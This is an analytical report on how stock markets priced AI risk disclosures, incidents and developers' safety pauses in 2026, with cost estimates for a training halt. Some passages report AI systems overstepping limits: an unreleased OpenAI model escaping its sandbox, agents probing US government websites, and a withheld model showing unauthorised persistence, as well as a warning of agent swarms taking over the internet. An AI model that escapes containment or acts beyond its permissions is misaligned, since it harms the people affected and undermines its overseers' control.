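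Companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias*, found that share prices reacted less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI incidents and company filings, cites this result.

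One explanation is that investors had already priced in some of the loss when they read the warning. If so, disclosure only moved part of the company's loss earlier and did not reduce the total.

A typical warning about AI risk probably doesn't change investors' expectations much. Allmendinger and colleagues cite figures showing that 12% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2023 and 72% did in 2025. Investors learn little about any one company when most companies give a similar warning.

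Disclosing a risk could also save a company money, because shareholders who sue find it harder to argue that the company misled them about it. Johannesson and colleagues report that AI cases made up more than 40% of the securities class actions that a Stanford Law School database classed as current trends in 2025.

Company size may explain the result just as well as either of these does. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft, account for 87% of the incidents whose type of risk the company disclosed. The same failure lowers a giant company's share price by a far smaller percentage than a small company's. If giant companies disclose more, disclosure will therefore be associated with smaller price drops even if it has no effect. A convincing test would compare companies of similar size, or the same company before and after it began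 to warn investors.

### Harms that companies leave out of their filings

Allmendinger and colleagues studied which AI harms companies tell investors about. This gives a rough idea of which harms companies expect to cost them money, but the study did not measure share prices.

The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. Language models assigned each incident, and each passage about AI risk in the filings, to one of 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's agreement with a human coder was 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed reports before and after the incident, so the researchers could check whether it had disclosed that type of risk.

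Half of the time, the company had not disclosed the relevant type of risk. Companies disclosed it for 67% of system failures, in which the AI made errors, broke down or came under attack. They disclosed it for only 2% (four of 169) of what the study calls social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to news and public information, and the concentration of power.

Alphabet's warnings to investors covered only one of two incidents at the company in November 2024. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm Alphabet had already disclosed as a risk. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and Alphabet disclosed no such risk before or afterwards.

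Companies disclosed only a few types of risk, but that does not fully explain why their warnings covered so few social harms. When Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types at random among each company's incidents within each year, existing warnings covered 29% of social harms on average, compared with 1% in the actual data. The figures for system failures were much closer, at 54% by chance and 62% in the actual data.

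The gap has also persisted as companies disclosed more about AI overall. The share of all incidents whose type of risk companies did not disclose fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social harms, the share was 99% before 2024 and has been 96% since.

This pattern is to be expected from the evidence on pollution, since no particular person can sue when the news becomes less reliable. If companies have judged this correctly, investors will not punish them much for causing social harms, and a developer that halts a model to prevent such a harm will save little money.

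But a filing shows what a company and its lawyers thought worth mentioning, not what an incident cost. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk for only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of 72, though many of these incidents plainly harmed the companies' own users or workers. One likely reason is that a single incident rarely matters to investors in a company that large. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents in the databases than any company with SEC filings except Alphabet.

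### AI risk in ordinary trading

Share prices may respond to AI risk gradually, so that the response can't be dated to a single incident. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) looked for such a response using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles published between 2016 and 2025. Shen sorted the news into four kinds of AI risk, estimated how sensitive each company's shares were to unexpected news of each kind, and tested whether more sensitive shares earned different returns.

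Only misinformation news had a reliable link to share returns. Shares in companies with the highest sensitivity to it returned 0.49–0.57% a month more than shares in those with the lowest, or about 6% a year, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. Investors seem to treat misinformation as a risk that affects many companies together and to expect a different return for bearing it.

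Shen's categories come from the same classification that Allmendinger and colleagues used, in which the misinformation group contains two very different risks. One is false or misleading output, which companies usually disclose. The other is damage to the wider supply of information, which they disclosed in none of 65 incidents. Investors may care only about the first, so Shen's findings may not conflict with the fact that companies say almost nothing about disinformation in their filings.

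*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) compares how shares in companies with high and low ESG scores performed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. ESG scores rate how well a company manages environmental, social and governance risks. Over the next two weeks, shares in low-scoring companies did 4 percentage points worse, after allowing for how much AI might raise each company's productivity. The difference came mainly from scores for data privacy and security. Options prices also showed that investors saw more risk of large losses.

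This suggests that investors valued a reputation for careful management once a new AI risk appeared. However, the comparison covers a single two-week period. If shares with low scores did badly in those two weeks for some other reason, a larger sample of companies would not fix the problem. The result also concerns companies exposed to AI made by others, and investors in an AI developer may weigh caution differently.

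### 14 September 2026: a call for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate, worldwide slowdown in AI development. He warned that within six to twelve months an AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, supported the idea. Stock markets reopened on Monday.

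The market as a whole hardly moved. The S&P 500 fell 0.48% and the Nasdaq Composite 0.56%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Individual AI shares moved much more, some up and some down. The closing prices in the table come from the Associated Press report *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026), and the mid-morning prices come from Fortune's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026).

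| Company | Change in share price | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | −10.7% | Close in Tokyo |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | Close |
| SpaceX | −2% | Close |
| Amazon | −1.6% | Mid-morning |
| Meta | +1.4% | Mid-morning |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | Mid-morning |
| Alphabet | Almost +2% | Mid-morning |
| Adobe | +5.3% | Close |
| Intuit | +5.5% | Close |
| Autodesk | +7.8% | Close |

Alphabet and Meta probably kept their mid-morning gains, since they dominate the S&P 500's communication services sector, which closed up 2.79%. The morning's losses at other chipmakers may not have lasted. Intel, AMD and Marvell were down 5–6% when Roytburg wrote, but the Nasdaq had recovered more than half of its early loss by the close.

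Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell equipment for AI far more than the companies that buy it. Nvidia earns money when Microsoft or Google builds a data centre. If AI progress slows, the buyers can stop building, keep earning from the data centres they have, and increase their cash flow. Luria compared this with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic.

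Dan Ives, another technology analyst, thought spending was not in danger. He believed that a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic would give Meta, software companies and other developers time to catch up, and that Chinese developers were not slowing down.

Neither account explains every price change. Luria's explains why Nvidia fell while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose, but not why Amazon fell, since it is also among the biggest builders of data centres. Ives's explains the gains at Meta and the software companies, but if spending were safe, Nvidia's shares should not have fallen. Ives was telling investors what they ought to think, though, so Nvidia's fall may only mean they disagreed.

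Software shares had fallen earlier in the year because investors feared that AI would let new competitors undercut software companies. An AI slowdown would postpone that threat, which gave these shares their own reason to rise. The rise also fits a simpler explanation, that investors who had worried for weeks that AI shares were overpriced sold them and bought whatever had become cheap.

There was other news that Monday. Fighting in the Middle East had pushed up oil prices, the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5%, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday at 88%. Higher interest rates reduce the value of profits far in the future, which matters for AI companies.

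But much of this had faded by the end of the day. Oil closed up 1%, and the bond yield was 4.98%, against 4.96% on Friday. Interest rates may explain some of the market's fall. But they also affect software companies, whose shares rose strongly, so they are a poor explanation for the gap of about 11 percentage points between Nvidia and Autodesk.

OpenAI's postponed stock market listing is a more serious problem for interpreting SoftBank's fall. In an interview published on the same Saturday as Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public, so SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, would have to wait longer for a chance to turn its stake into cash.

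If OpenAI made up 40% of SoftBank's value, and investors sold SoftBank only because they thought OpenAI was worth less, a 10.7% fall would mean they had cut OpenAI's value by 27% in a weekend. That is a large cut for a slowdown that Altman had only endorsed, so the delayed listing and the general fall in Asian technology shares probably contributed. South Korea's main index fell 3.3% the same day because of Samsung and SK Hynix.

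Nvidia's fall is easier to interpret but less unusual. Its return was 2.8 percentage points below the Nasdaq's. If Nvidia's abnormal returns have a daily standard deviation of 2.5%, a gap at least that far below the Nasdaq would occur by chance on about one day in eight.

Even if Amodei's essay caused the whole 2.8% fall, the fall would reflect a change in investors' expectations, not the cost of an actual slowdown. Luria pointed out that the developers had announced no moratorium on training, and President Trump played down the need for the government to restrain AI. If an actual slowdown would cost Nvidia 30% of its value, a 2.8% fall means investors thought a slowdown was about 9 percentage points more likely than they had on Friday.

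The day is more useful as evidence of who would bear the cost. Shares in chipmakers fell, while shares in several of their largest customers rose. Carmakers' suppliers also lose value when the carmakers announce large recalls, but chipmakers may be more vulnerable because AI companies can stop buying chips and keep using the ones they own.

### 30 November 2026: Anthropic's pause

Anthropic raised a record $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts on human values and intentions). The shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic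 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Associated Press).

Two other outlets give the same closing figures to a second decimal place, a rise of 15.86% for Anthropic and 1.45% for the Nasdaq. They are EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) and a report for the Korean news site iNews24 by 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. The simplest adjustment for the market is to subtract one from the other:

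return net of the Nasdaq = 15.86% − 1.45% = 14.41%

Anthropic was worth about $1.23 trillion before the rise, so the gain was roughly $177 billion. That would be a large reward for a six-week delay, and some press coverage treated it as one. 정 reported that some in the market thought the safety measures had increased trust in the company.

The subtraction assumes that Anthropic's shares normally rise 1% when the Nasdaq rises 1%. An event study would estimate this relationship from at least a hundred ordinary trading days, but Anthropic had only six earlier sessions: two in the week of its listing, three before the Thanksgiving holiday and one after it. Six sessions are too few to estimate it, especially the first six after a listing, when investors are still working out what the company is worth.

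Choosing a different benchmark changes the answer, though not its direction.

| Benchmark | Benchmark's rise | Anthropic's rise beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | 1.45% | 14.4 points |
| Nasdaq, if Anthropic moves twice as much | 2.90% | 13.0 points |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | 2.74% | 13.1 points |
| Alphabet | 7.4% | 8.5 points |

The Nasdaq figure may also include some of Anthropic's own gain. If the index already included Anthropic at its full market value, and its companies were worth $40 trillion in total, Anthropic accounted for about a third of the day's 1.45% rise.

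A bigger difficulty is how much the shares moved on other days. On Friday 27 November, one session before Amodei announced the delay, they rose 10.98% while the Nasdaq rose 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). They beat the index by 8.7 points that day. Monday's 14.4 points would be significant at the 5% level only if the shares' ordinary daily movements had a standard deviation below about 7.4%. Friday's rise makes that doubtful, though it would be a safe assumption for most large companies.

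Monday's gain may have continued a rise that began on Friday. The closing prices imply that Anthropic's shares ended Wednesday 25 November at about $82.80, just below the $83 that investors had paid in the offering. They then gained 29% in two sessions, with more than a third of the dollar gain coming on Friday. This suggests that some buyers were looking for a bargain after the price had dropped below $83. If news of the delay had leaked, the pause could also explain Friday's rise, but other technology shares rose that day too, which points to a more general cause.

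Only a small part of Anthropic was available to trade, which can make prices jump. The company raised $81 billion at $83 a share, so it sold about 976 million shares, or some 7% of the company. On Monday 336 million shares traded, about a third of the offering. 정 notes that this was 2.3 times Friday's volume, but American exchanges close early on the day after Thanksgiving, so Monday's hourly volume was only about a quarter higher.

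There was also other news about Anthropic besides the delay. Rumours had spread over the weekend that it had found a way to defeat encryption (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Fortune). On Monday Reuters reported that the company had discovered weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Shares in computer security companies rose sharply, with Cloudflare gaining 11.9%, Palo Alto Networks 10.1%, Zscaler 8.8% and CrowdStrike 8.3%.

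Investors may have valued Anthropic more highly because its model had made an important discovery, or worried that the discovery would bring regulation. Either way, the gains at the security companies suggest that the encryption news moved share prices by several per cent, enough to account for a good part of Anthropic's rise.

The timing also suggests that something besides the pause affected the share price. Amodei published the announcement before trading began, and the shares opened about 7% higher, then rose another 8% from the opening price by the close. If share prices reflect news at once, as event studies assume, the effect of the pause was in the opening price and the later gain had another cause. But the opening price would also have reflected the weekend's rumours, and investors may have needed several hours to digest an essay of more than 4,000 words.

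Alphabet's 7.4% rise is puzzling if the pause was the day's main news. Alphabet could gain from a delay at Anthropic, a rival, but then Anthropic's shares should have fallen. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, but the stake is too small to explain the rise. A 15% stake would have gained about $29 billion that day, less than 1% of Alphabet's value if Alphabet was worth $3 trillion or more. Other news must have raised Alphabet's shares, and it may have raised Anthropic's too.

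Besides the delay, Amodei's announcement included a call for mandatory testing of AI models and for limits on training or releasing models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop the next one. Investors who expected Congress to adopt Amodei's proposals might have bought the shares because the law would slow Anthropic's rivals as well.

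Investors might also have feared something worse than a six-week delay. After a weekend of rumours about broken encryption, they could have been relieved to learn of a short pause with no incident behind it. Shares can rise for the same reason when a company reveals a defect that will cost less than investors had feared.

The share price therefore gives only a very wide range for the effect of the pause. If everything else that day had an effect between a 5% fall and a 20% rise, the effect of the pause was between a rise of about 19% and a fall of about 6%. A 2% loss, at the high end for recalls, would have been about $25 billion and still impossible to detect.

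A very large loss is less likely. If the pause had cost Anthropic 10% of its value, other news and ordinary trading would have had to add about 24 points in a single day. Chip shares, which had fallen on 14 September, also rose on 30 November, so investors do not seem to have taken the delay as the start of an industry-wide slowdown. They may have thought six weeks was too short to matter, but Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

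### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. Time reported on 18 August that the company had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. It paused training again hours later (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

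OpenAI was still a private company, so no share price measured the effect on it. Investors' reactions could appear only in the share prices of other companies, such as SoftBank, which owned part of OpenAI, or Nvidia, whose chips train AI models.

When a company loses value, the share price of a company that has invested in it falls by a smaller percentage. If SoftBank had 40% of its value in OpenAI, and OpenAI lost 2% of its value because of a pause, SoftBank's shares would fall by 0.8%. If SoftBank's daily returns had a standard deviation of 3%, its shares would have to fall by about 5.9% in a day for the drop to be statistically significant, which would require OpenAI to lose about 15% of its value. The share price of a company with only 5% of its value in OpenAI would be useless for measuring the loss. For the same reason, General Motors' share price was a poor guide to the damage at Cruise.

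Shares in suppliers such as Nvidia are even harder to interpret. A developer that pauses training can use the same chips to serve customers, and it has usually ordered its next chips long before the pause. Nvidia would lose sales to OpenAI only if a pause lasted long enough for OpenAI to cut its orders. Nvidia's shares could also fall if investors took the pause as a sign that other developers would stop too, but that fall would reflect fears about the whole industry. If the shares did not fall, that would show very little about the cost to OpenAI.

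A pause at OpenAI could raise or lower rivals' share prices. Alphabet might gain customers, or investors might worry that Alphabet's models would misbehave in the same way. If these effects cancelled out, Alphabet's share price would not change.

Researchers have had some success studying other companies' shares by averaging over many events. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines returns around major model releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and other developers. It finds that companies whose shares had closely followed an index of AI shares, after allowing for the wider market, earned higher returns than those whose shares had not, particularly around the release dates.

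A pause might have the opposite effect of a release and lower the returns of the companies most exposed to AI. Chipmakers' losses on 14 September would be consistent with that. But this method also measures how the market in general values news about AI progress, so it could show a large loss for exposed companies even if the pause cost OpenAI nothing.

The dates also make it hard to measure how investors reacted. Condon places OpenAI's first pause in July, after the company disclosed a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, but Heath reported it as news in the middle of August. If investors had known about the pause since July, share prices would not have reacted to it around 18 August, however much it had cost.

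The September pause has a clear date, but its effect on share prices is hard to separate from that of other news. OpenAI announced it after markets had closed, so investors could first respond on Monday 28 September. By then they also knew about the incidents on government websites, and President Trump had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers and had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". That Monday, OpenAI also said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

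Even a very careful study of SoftBank's or Nvidia's shares on that Monday could not separate the effects of the failure, the pause, the delayed release and the diplomacy. Averaging across many pauses could separate them, but a researcher would need about 110 independent pauses for an 80% chance of detecting a 2% loss at OpenAI through SoftBank's shares, on the assumptions above. If OpenAI lists its shares in 2027 and they have a daily standard deviation of 5%, about 50 pauses would be enough.

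## Estimating what a safety halt would cost an AI developer

The share prices of 2026 are too noisy to show what a pause costs an AI developer, but we can estimate the parts of the cost and add them up. For a company like Anthropic, six weeks without training its next model might waste $1.4 billion of computing, about 0.1% of the company's value. Most of the remaining cost depends on how much business the company permanently loses to rivals. The total ranges from well under 1% of the company's value to about 6%, depending on the assumptions.

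### The break-even probability

Suppose a developer suspects that a model has a dangerous fault. If it halts, it pays for idle machines (*D*), loses business to rivals (*R*) and loses whatever investors deduct once they learn why it stopped (*I*). If it carries on, it loses nothing unless the fault comes to light, which has probability *p* and would cost *L*. With every cost as a share of the company's value, halting is cheaper when:

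D + R + I < p × L

The break-even probability is therefore (D + R + I) ÷ L. If halting costs 3% of the company's value and later exposure costs 20%, halting pays when the chance of exposure is above 15%.

A developer can therefore be wrong about most of its alarms and still benefit overall from halting. If it halts for twenty alarms on these terms, it gains as long as more than three of the faults would otherwise have surfaced. This matters because OpenAI expects to have to pause again as new problems emerge, as Condon reported.

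The table gives the break-even probability for other values.

| Cost of halting | Exposure costs 10% | Exposure costs 20% | Exposure costs 50% | Exposure costs 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 3% | 30% | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| 6% | 60% | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The loss from exposure is the hardest input to choose. General Motors shares fell 5% on their worst day in the ignition switch affair, while Volkswagen shares fell 33% in two days. If halting costs 3% of share value, the break-even probability of exposure is 60% using the General Motors figure and 9% using Volkswagen's.

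The simple formula overstates the benefit of halting in two ways. First, it assumes that a halt removes the fault. If there is a 5% chance that the fault will surface even after a halt, the developer gains only from the reduction in risk, and the break-even rises from 15% to 20%. Second, it treats a future loss as equal to one today. At an interest rate of 10%, a 20% loss two years from now is equivalent to 16.5% today, which raises the break-even to 18%. However, a fault may do more damage the longer the developer leaves it, as the evidence on medical devices suggests, and a larger *L* lowers the break-even.

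### What six idle weeks cost

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), a report on the prospectus for its stock market listing. That is about $2.1 billion every six weeks. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus, gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, about twice the quarterly average for the first half. If spending on computing grew as fast, six weeks of it now costs about $4.3 billion.

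A pause would not waste most of that. Anthropic delayed only pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, and kept serving customers. If pretraining would have used a third of Anthropic's computing, the idle machines cost $1.4 billion, or 0.1% of the $1.23 trillion at which investors valued the company just before it announced the delay.

An estimate from the price of the chips gives a similar order of magnitude. Suppose a developer owns 200,000 AI chips that cost $50,000 each, including their share of the network and the building, and that last five years. The $10 billion cluster loses $2 billion of its value a year, or $230 million in six weeks, whether or not it runs. If the chips last only three years, the six-week loss is $380 million. Savings on electricity reduce the cost of a pause only slightly. At 2 kilowatts a chip and $80 a megawatt-hour, the cluster uses about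 $32 million of power in six weeks, most of which the developer saves by switching it off.

If the developer rents the same chips at $3 an hour each, six weeks cost about $600 million. At that price, $1.4 billion would rent somewhat more than 450,000 chips for the same six weeks, so the two estimates agree if Anthropic's next model needs a cluster of roughly that size.

A halt costs less if the developer can use the chips for other work. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September, between its two training pauses, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of its Astra model had strained its capacity. A company that is turning away paying customers can earn money from chips it takes off training. If other work recovers 80% of the chips' cost, the $1.4 billion falls to about $0.3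 billion. If new subscribers bring in more than the chips cost to run, the direct cost disappears. However, a cluster built for one large training run may not suit millions of small requests.

Moving staff to safety work costs even less. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees made this move during the delay. At an assumed $1 million a year each, 100 employees cost about $12 million over six weeks, and the company gets their work in return.

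The safeguards that a developer adds during a pause may cost more than the pause. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring of models in training and testing adds about 20% to the cost of running those models, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. A developer that spends $4.3 billion on computing in six weeks spends about $37 billion a year. If it monitored a quarter of that computing, monitoring would cost nearly $1.9 billion every year.

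### Why a short pause may cost little

A developer that pauses training can still sell its existing models. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $1.3 billion a week. If its next model would raise that by 20%, a six-week delay would cost about $1.6 billion in sales. Even if all of this were profit, it would be only 0.13% of the company's value.

A pause also doesn't necessarily delay the next product. According to 刘, OpenAI's August pause stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. Some of that work then resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

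Customers may also be slow to leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that Anthropic had 54% of the business market for AI coding tools. It argues that these customers have built Anthropic's tool so deeply into their own systems that they will not switch even if a rival has a better model.

Holding back a model can even help a developer's reputation. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release in April 2026, Fortune (2026) suggested that the decision could benefit the company in the long run. Investors valued Anthropic at about $380 billion at the time, and at more than three times that by late November. The decision evidently didn't prevent this growth, but it is impossible to say whether it contributed, because Anthropic's revenue was also rising extremely fast.

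Anthropic can also easily afford a pause. By Mowshowitz's account, it had $131 billion in hand before its listing, about thirty times its computing bill for six weeks. OpenAI could less easily afford one. 刘 cites reports that its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, while revenue rose only from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion and disappointed some investors. Those results cover the months before its pauses, so they don't show what the pauses cost. But OpenAI loses almost $1 billion a week and needs investors to keep funding it, and a delay may make its next funding round more expensive.

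### Why it may cost far more

Anthropic's current profits account for very little of its market value. Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, which works out to a profit of about $7.4 billion a year. At an interest rate of 10%, a company that earned that much forever would be worth $74 billion, or 6% of Anthropic's $1.23 trillion value. Investors are paying for growth that depends on models the company has not built yet. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026), the finance professor Aswath Damodaran's valuation of $1.475 trillion rests on assumptions about revenue in 2036.

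If all of those future profits arrived six weeks late, the company would lose 1.1% of its value, or about $13 billion, at the same interest rate. That is nine times the cost of the idle machines, even if no customer leaves.

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives a rough idea of what falling behind costs. Its quarterly revenue grew by only 45%, after growing by about 140% between the first and second quarters. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to rivals' and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The company's value on prediction markets fell by about 4%, or about $49 billion, when the results came out. He thinks the fall was that small because traders already knew about the problem. The evidence is thin, since prediction markets are small and some people blamed the slowdown on a seasonal dip in demand, but it concerns the same company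 and the same kind of setback that a delayed model would cause.

PitchBook's note puts the half-life of a lead on performance tests at six to twelve months. At that rate, an extra six weeks without a new model would shrink a lead by 8% to 15%. If the lead accounted for a fifth of the company's value and the company never regained what it lost, the delay would cost 1.5% to 3% of that value. When Amodei announced the delay, he argued that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, the loss could be larger, because six weeks could use up half of a three-month lead.

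Faster progress makes each week of delay more expensive. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. METR based the estimate on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff.

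Suppose a rival's models double in some measure of ability every four months. A developer that was level with the rival and pauses for six weeks falls behind by a factor of 1.27. If the doubling time is two months, the factor is 1.61. The developer also has to do its next round of research with weaker AI assistants. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan in the prospectus is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

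Investors may also take a pause as a sign of bad news. 刘 reports that some people online suspected OpenAI's August pause was marketing or a cover for a training run that was going badly, and outsiders could not rule this out. If investors see a 10% chance that a pause hides a failure that would cut the company's value by 20%, they should mark the shares down by 2%, even when the safety reason is genuine.

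### Adding the parts together

The next table combines these figures for a company worth $1.23 trillion. The low estimate assumes that the idle chips are used for other work and that only a quarter of future profits are delayed. The high estimate assumes that the chips stay idle, all future profits are delayed, and rivals permanently take 3% of future business.

| Cost, as a share of company value | Low estimate | High estimate | High estimate, if rivals also halt |
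|---|---|---|---|
| Idle machines | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Later profits | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Business lost to rivals | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| What the news reveals | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Total | 0.3% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| Break-even if exposure costs 20% | 1.6% | 31% | 16% |

The range is wide because nobody has measured how many customers a developer loses when it pauses. Better figures for chips or electricity would barely change it. A board could narrow the range by finding out how many of the company's customers could switch to a rival within six weeks, and how many of those would come back.

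### Pausing training, withholding a release and withdrawing a model

The estimates above are for a pause in training, which takes nothing away from customers. Withholding a finished model is usually more expensive, because the developer has already paid to train it and loses the sales at once. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Beaumont reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent at its tasks but did not sufficiently avoid unauthorised behaviour. The money spent on training should not affect the decision, since the company cannot get it back either way. The company can still use the model to develop a safer version, so the model keeps some of its value.

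Withdrawing a model that customers already use comes closest to a product recall. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay published that month, points out that an outsider could hardly tell such an order from a voluntary pause, although a planned pause would stop work on the next model before its release. The cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, fearing that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. Fortune also said that foreign customers might switch to suppliers in their own countries.

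Suppose a model brings in 40% of a company's revenue of $1.3 billion a week, and half of its users switch to an older model while it is unavailable. A six-week withdrawal would cost about $1.6 billion in sales, or only 0.13% of the value of a company worth $1.23 trillion. But if one in ten of the model's customers never came back, the company would lose 4% of its customers. If those customers were as valuable as the rest, the company's value would fall by about $49 billion.

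Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the quarter after the June order, but much more slowly than before. The suspension may be part of the reason, along with the weaker models that Mowshowitz blames.

### Halting alone or together

If every rival halts for the same six weeks, none of them can use the time to take the others' customers. In the high estimate, this cuts the cost from 6.2% to 3.2% and the break-even chance of exposure from 31% to 16%. A company that puts its chance of exposure at 25% would therefore halt only if its rivals did too.

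Luria, the analyst who thought a slowdown would hurt chipmakers most, told Roytburg that developers would either race together or agree to slow together. In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out most slowing measures unless the whole industry adopted them. A month later, the company delayed its next model by six weeks on its own. That delay may be too short to contradict his reading, since a lone halt costs more with every week that rivals keep working.

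If American developers halted together, Chinese developers could still continue. Ortutay reports that Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week halt would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Chinese developers could also win customers who would otherwise have bought an American model, although security rules and mistrust would stop some businesses from switching.

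A joint halt threatens suppliers more than a halt by one developer, because a rival may buy the chips that one developer gives up, but if all developers stop buying, the chips have no obvious buyer. Existing contracts delay the loss. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's future commitments at about $265.6 billion, and Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably by a broader count. If such contracts require payment whether or not the developer uses the machines, the developer would bear the whole cost of a short pause. In a long pause, suppliers would lose their next contracts, and lenders who financed the data centres would share the loss.

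### Why society's break-even is lower

Shareholders in a company with limited liability can lose their whole investment but owe nothing more. If a court awards $200 billion in damages against a developer worth $50 billion, the victims can collect roughly $50 billion plus any insurance. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because damages beyond its worth cannot deter it.

Suppose a developer is worth $1.23 trillion and halting would cost it 3% of that, or $37 billion. Suppose also that a fault in its model could destroy the company and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so halting is worth it to them if it prevents a catastrophe that had more than a 3% chance of happening.

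The calculation for society uses different costs and a larger loss. Part of the developer's $37 billion cost is business that moves to rivals, which isn't a loss to the economy. Suppose that part is $25 billion, leaving $12 billion, and that users lose another $40 billion by waiting for a better model. A halt then costs society $52 billion and could prevent $11.2 trillion of damage, so it breaks even if the probability of that damage is about 0.5%. At a probability of 1%, society would gain from a halt that shareholders would reject.

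The gap narrows if a rival would cause the same disaster anyway. If there is an 80% chance of that, a lone halt prevents only a fifth of the expected damage, and society's break-even rises to 2.3%. A joint halt is worth more to society and costs the companies less because rivals stop too.

Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that a lot of damage could fall outside the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found that 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe threats to the business. In those pages, Anthropic warns that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company also lists lawsuits, regulatory action, reputational damage and lost customers among the possible consequences of a harmful event (EconoTimes).

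These are mostly the consequences that affect shareholders, because a prospectus exists to inform investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus for the public. Markets have penalised companies only weakly for harming outsiders, so even damage a company could afford to pay for may not lower its share price.

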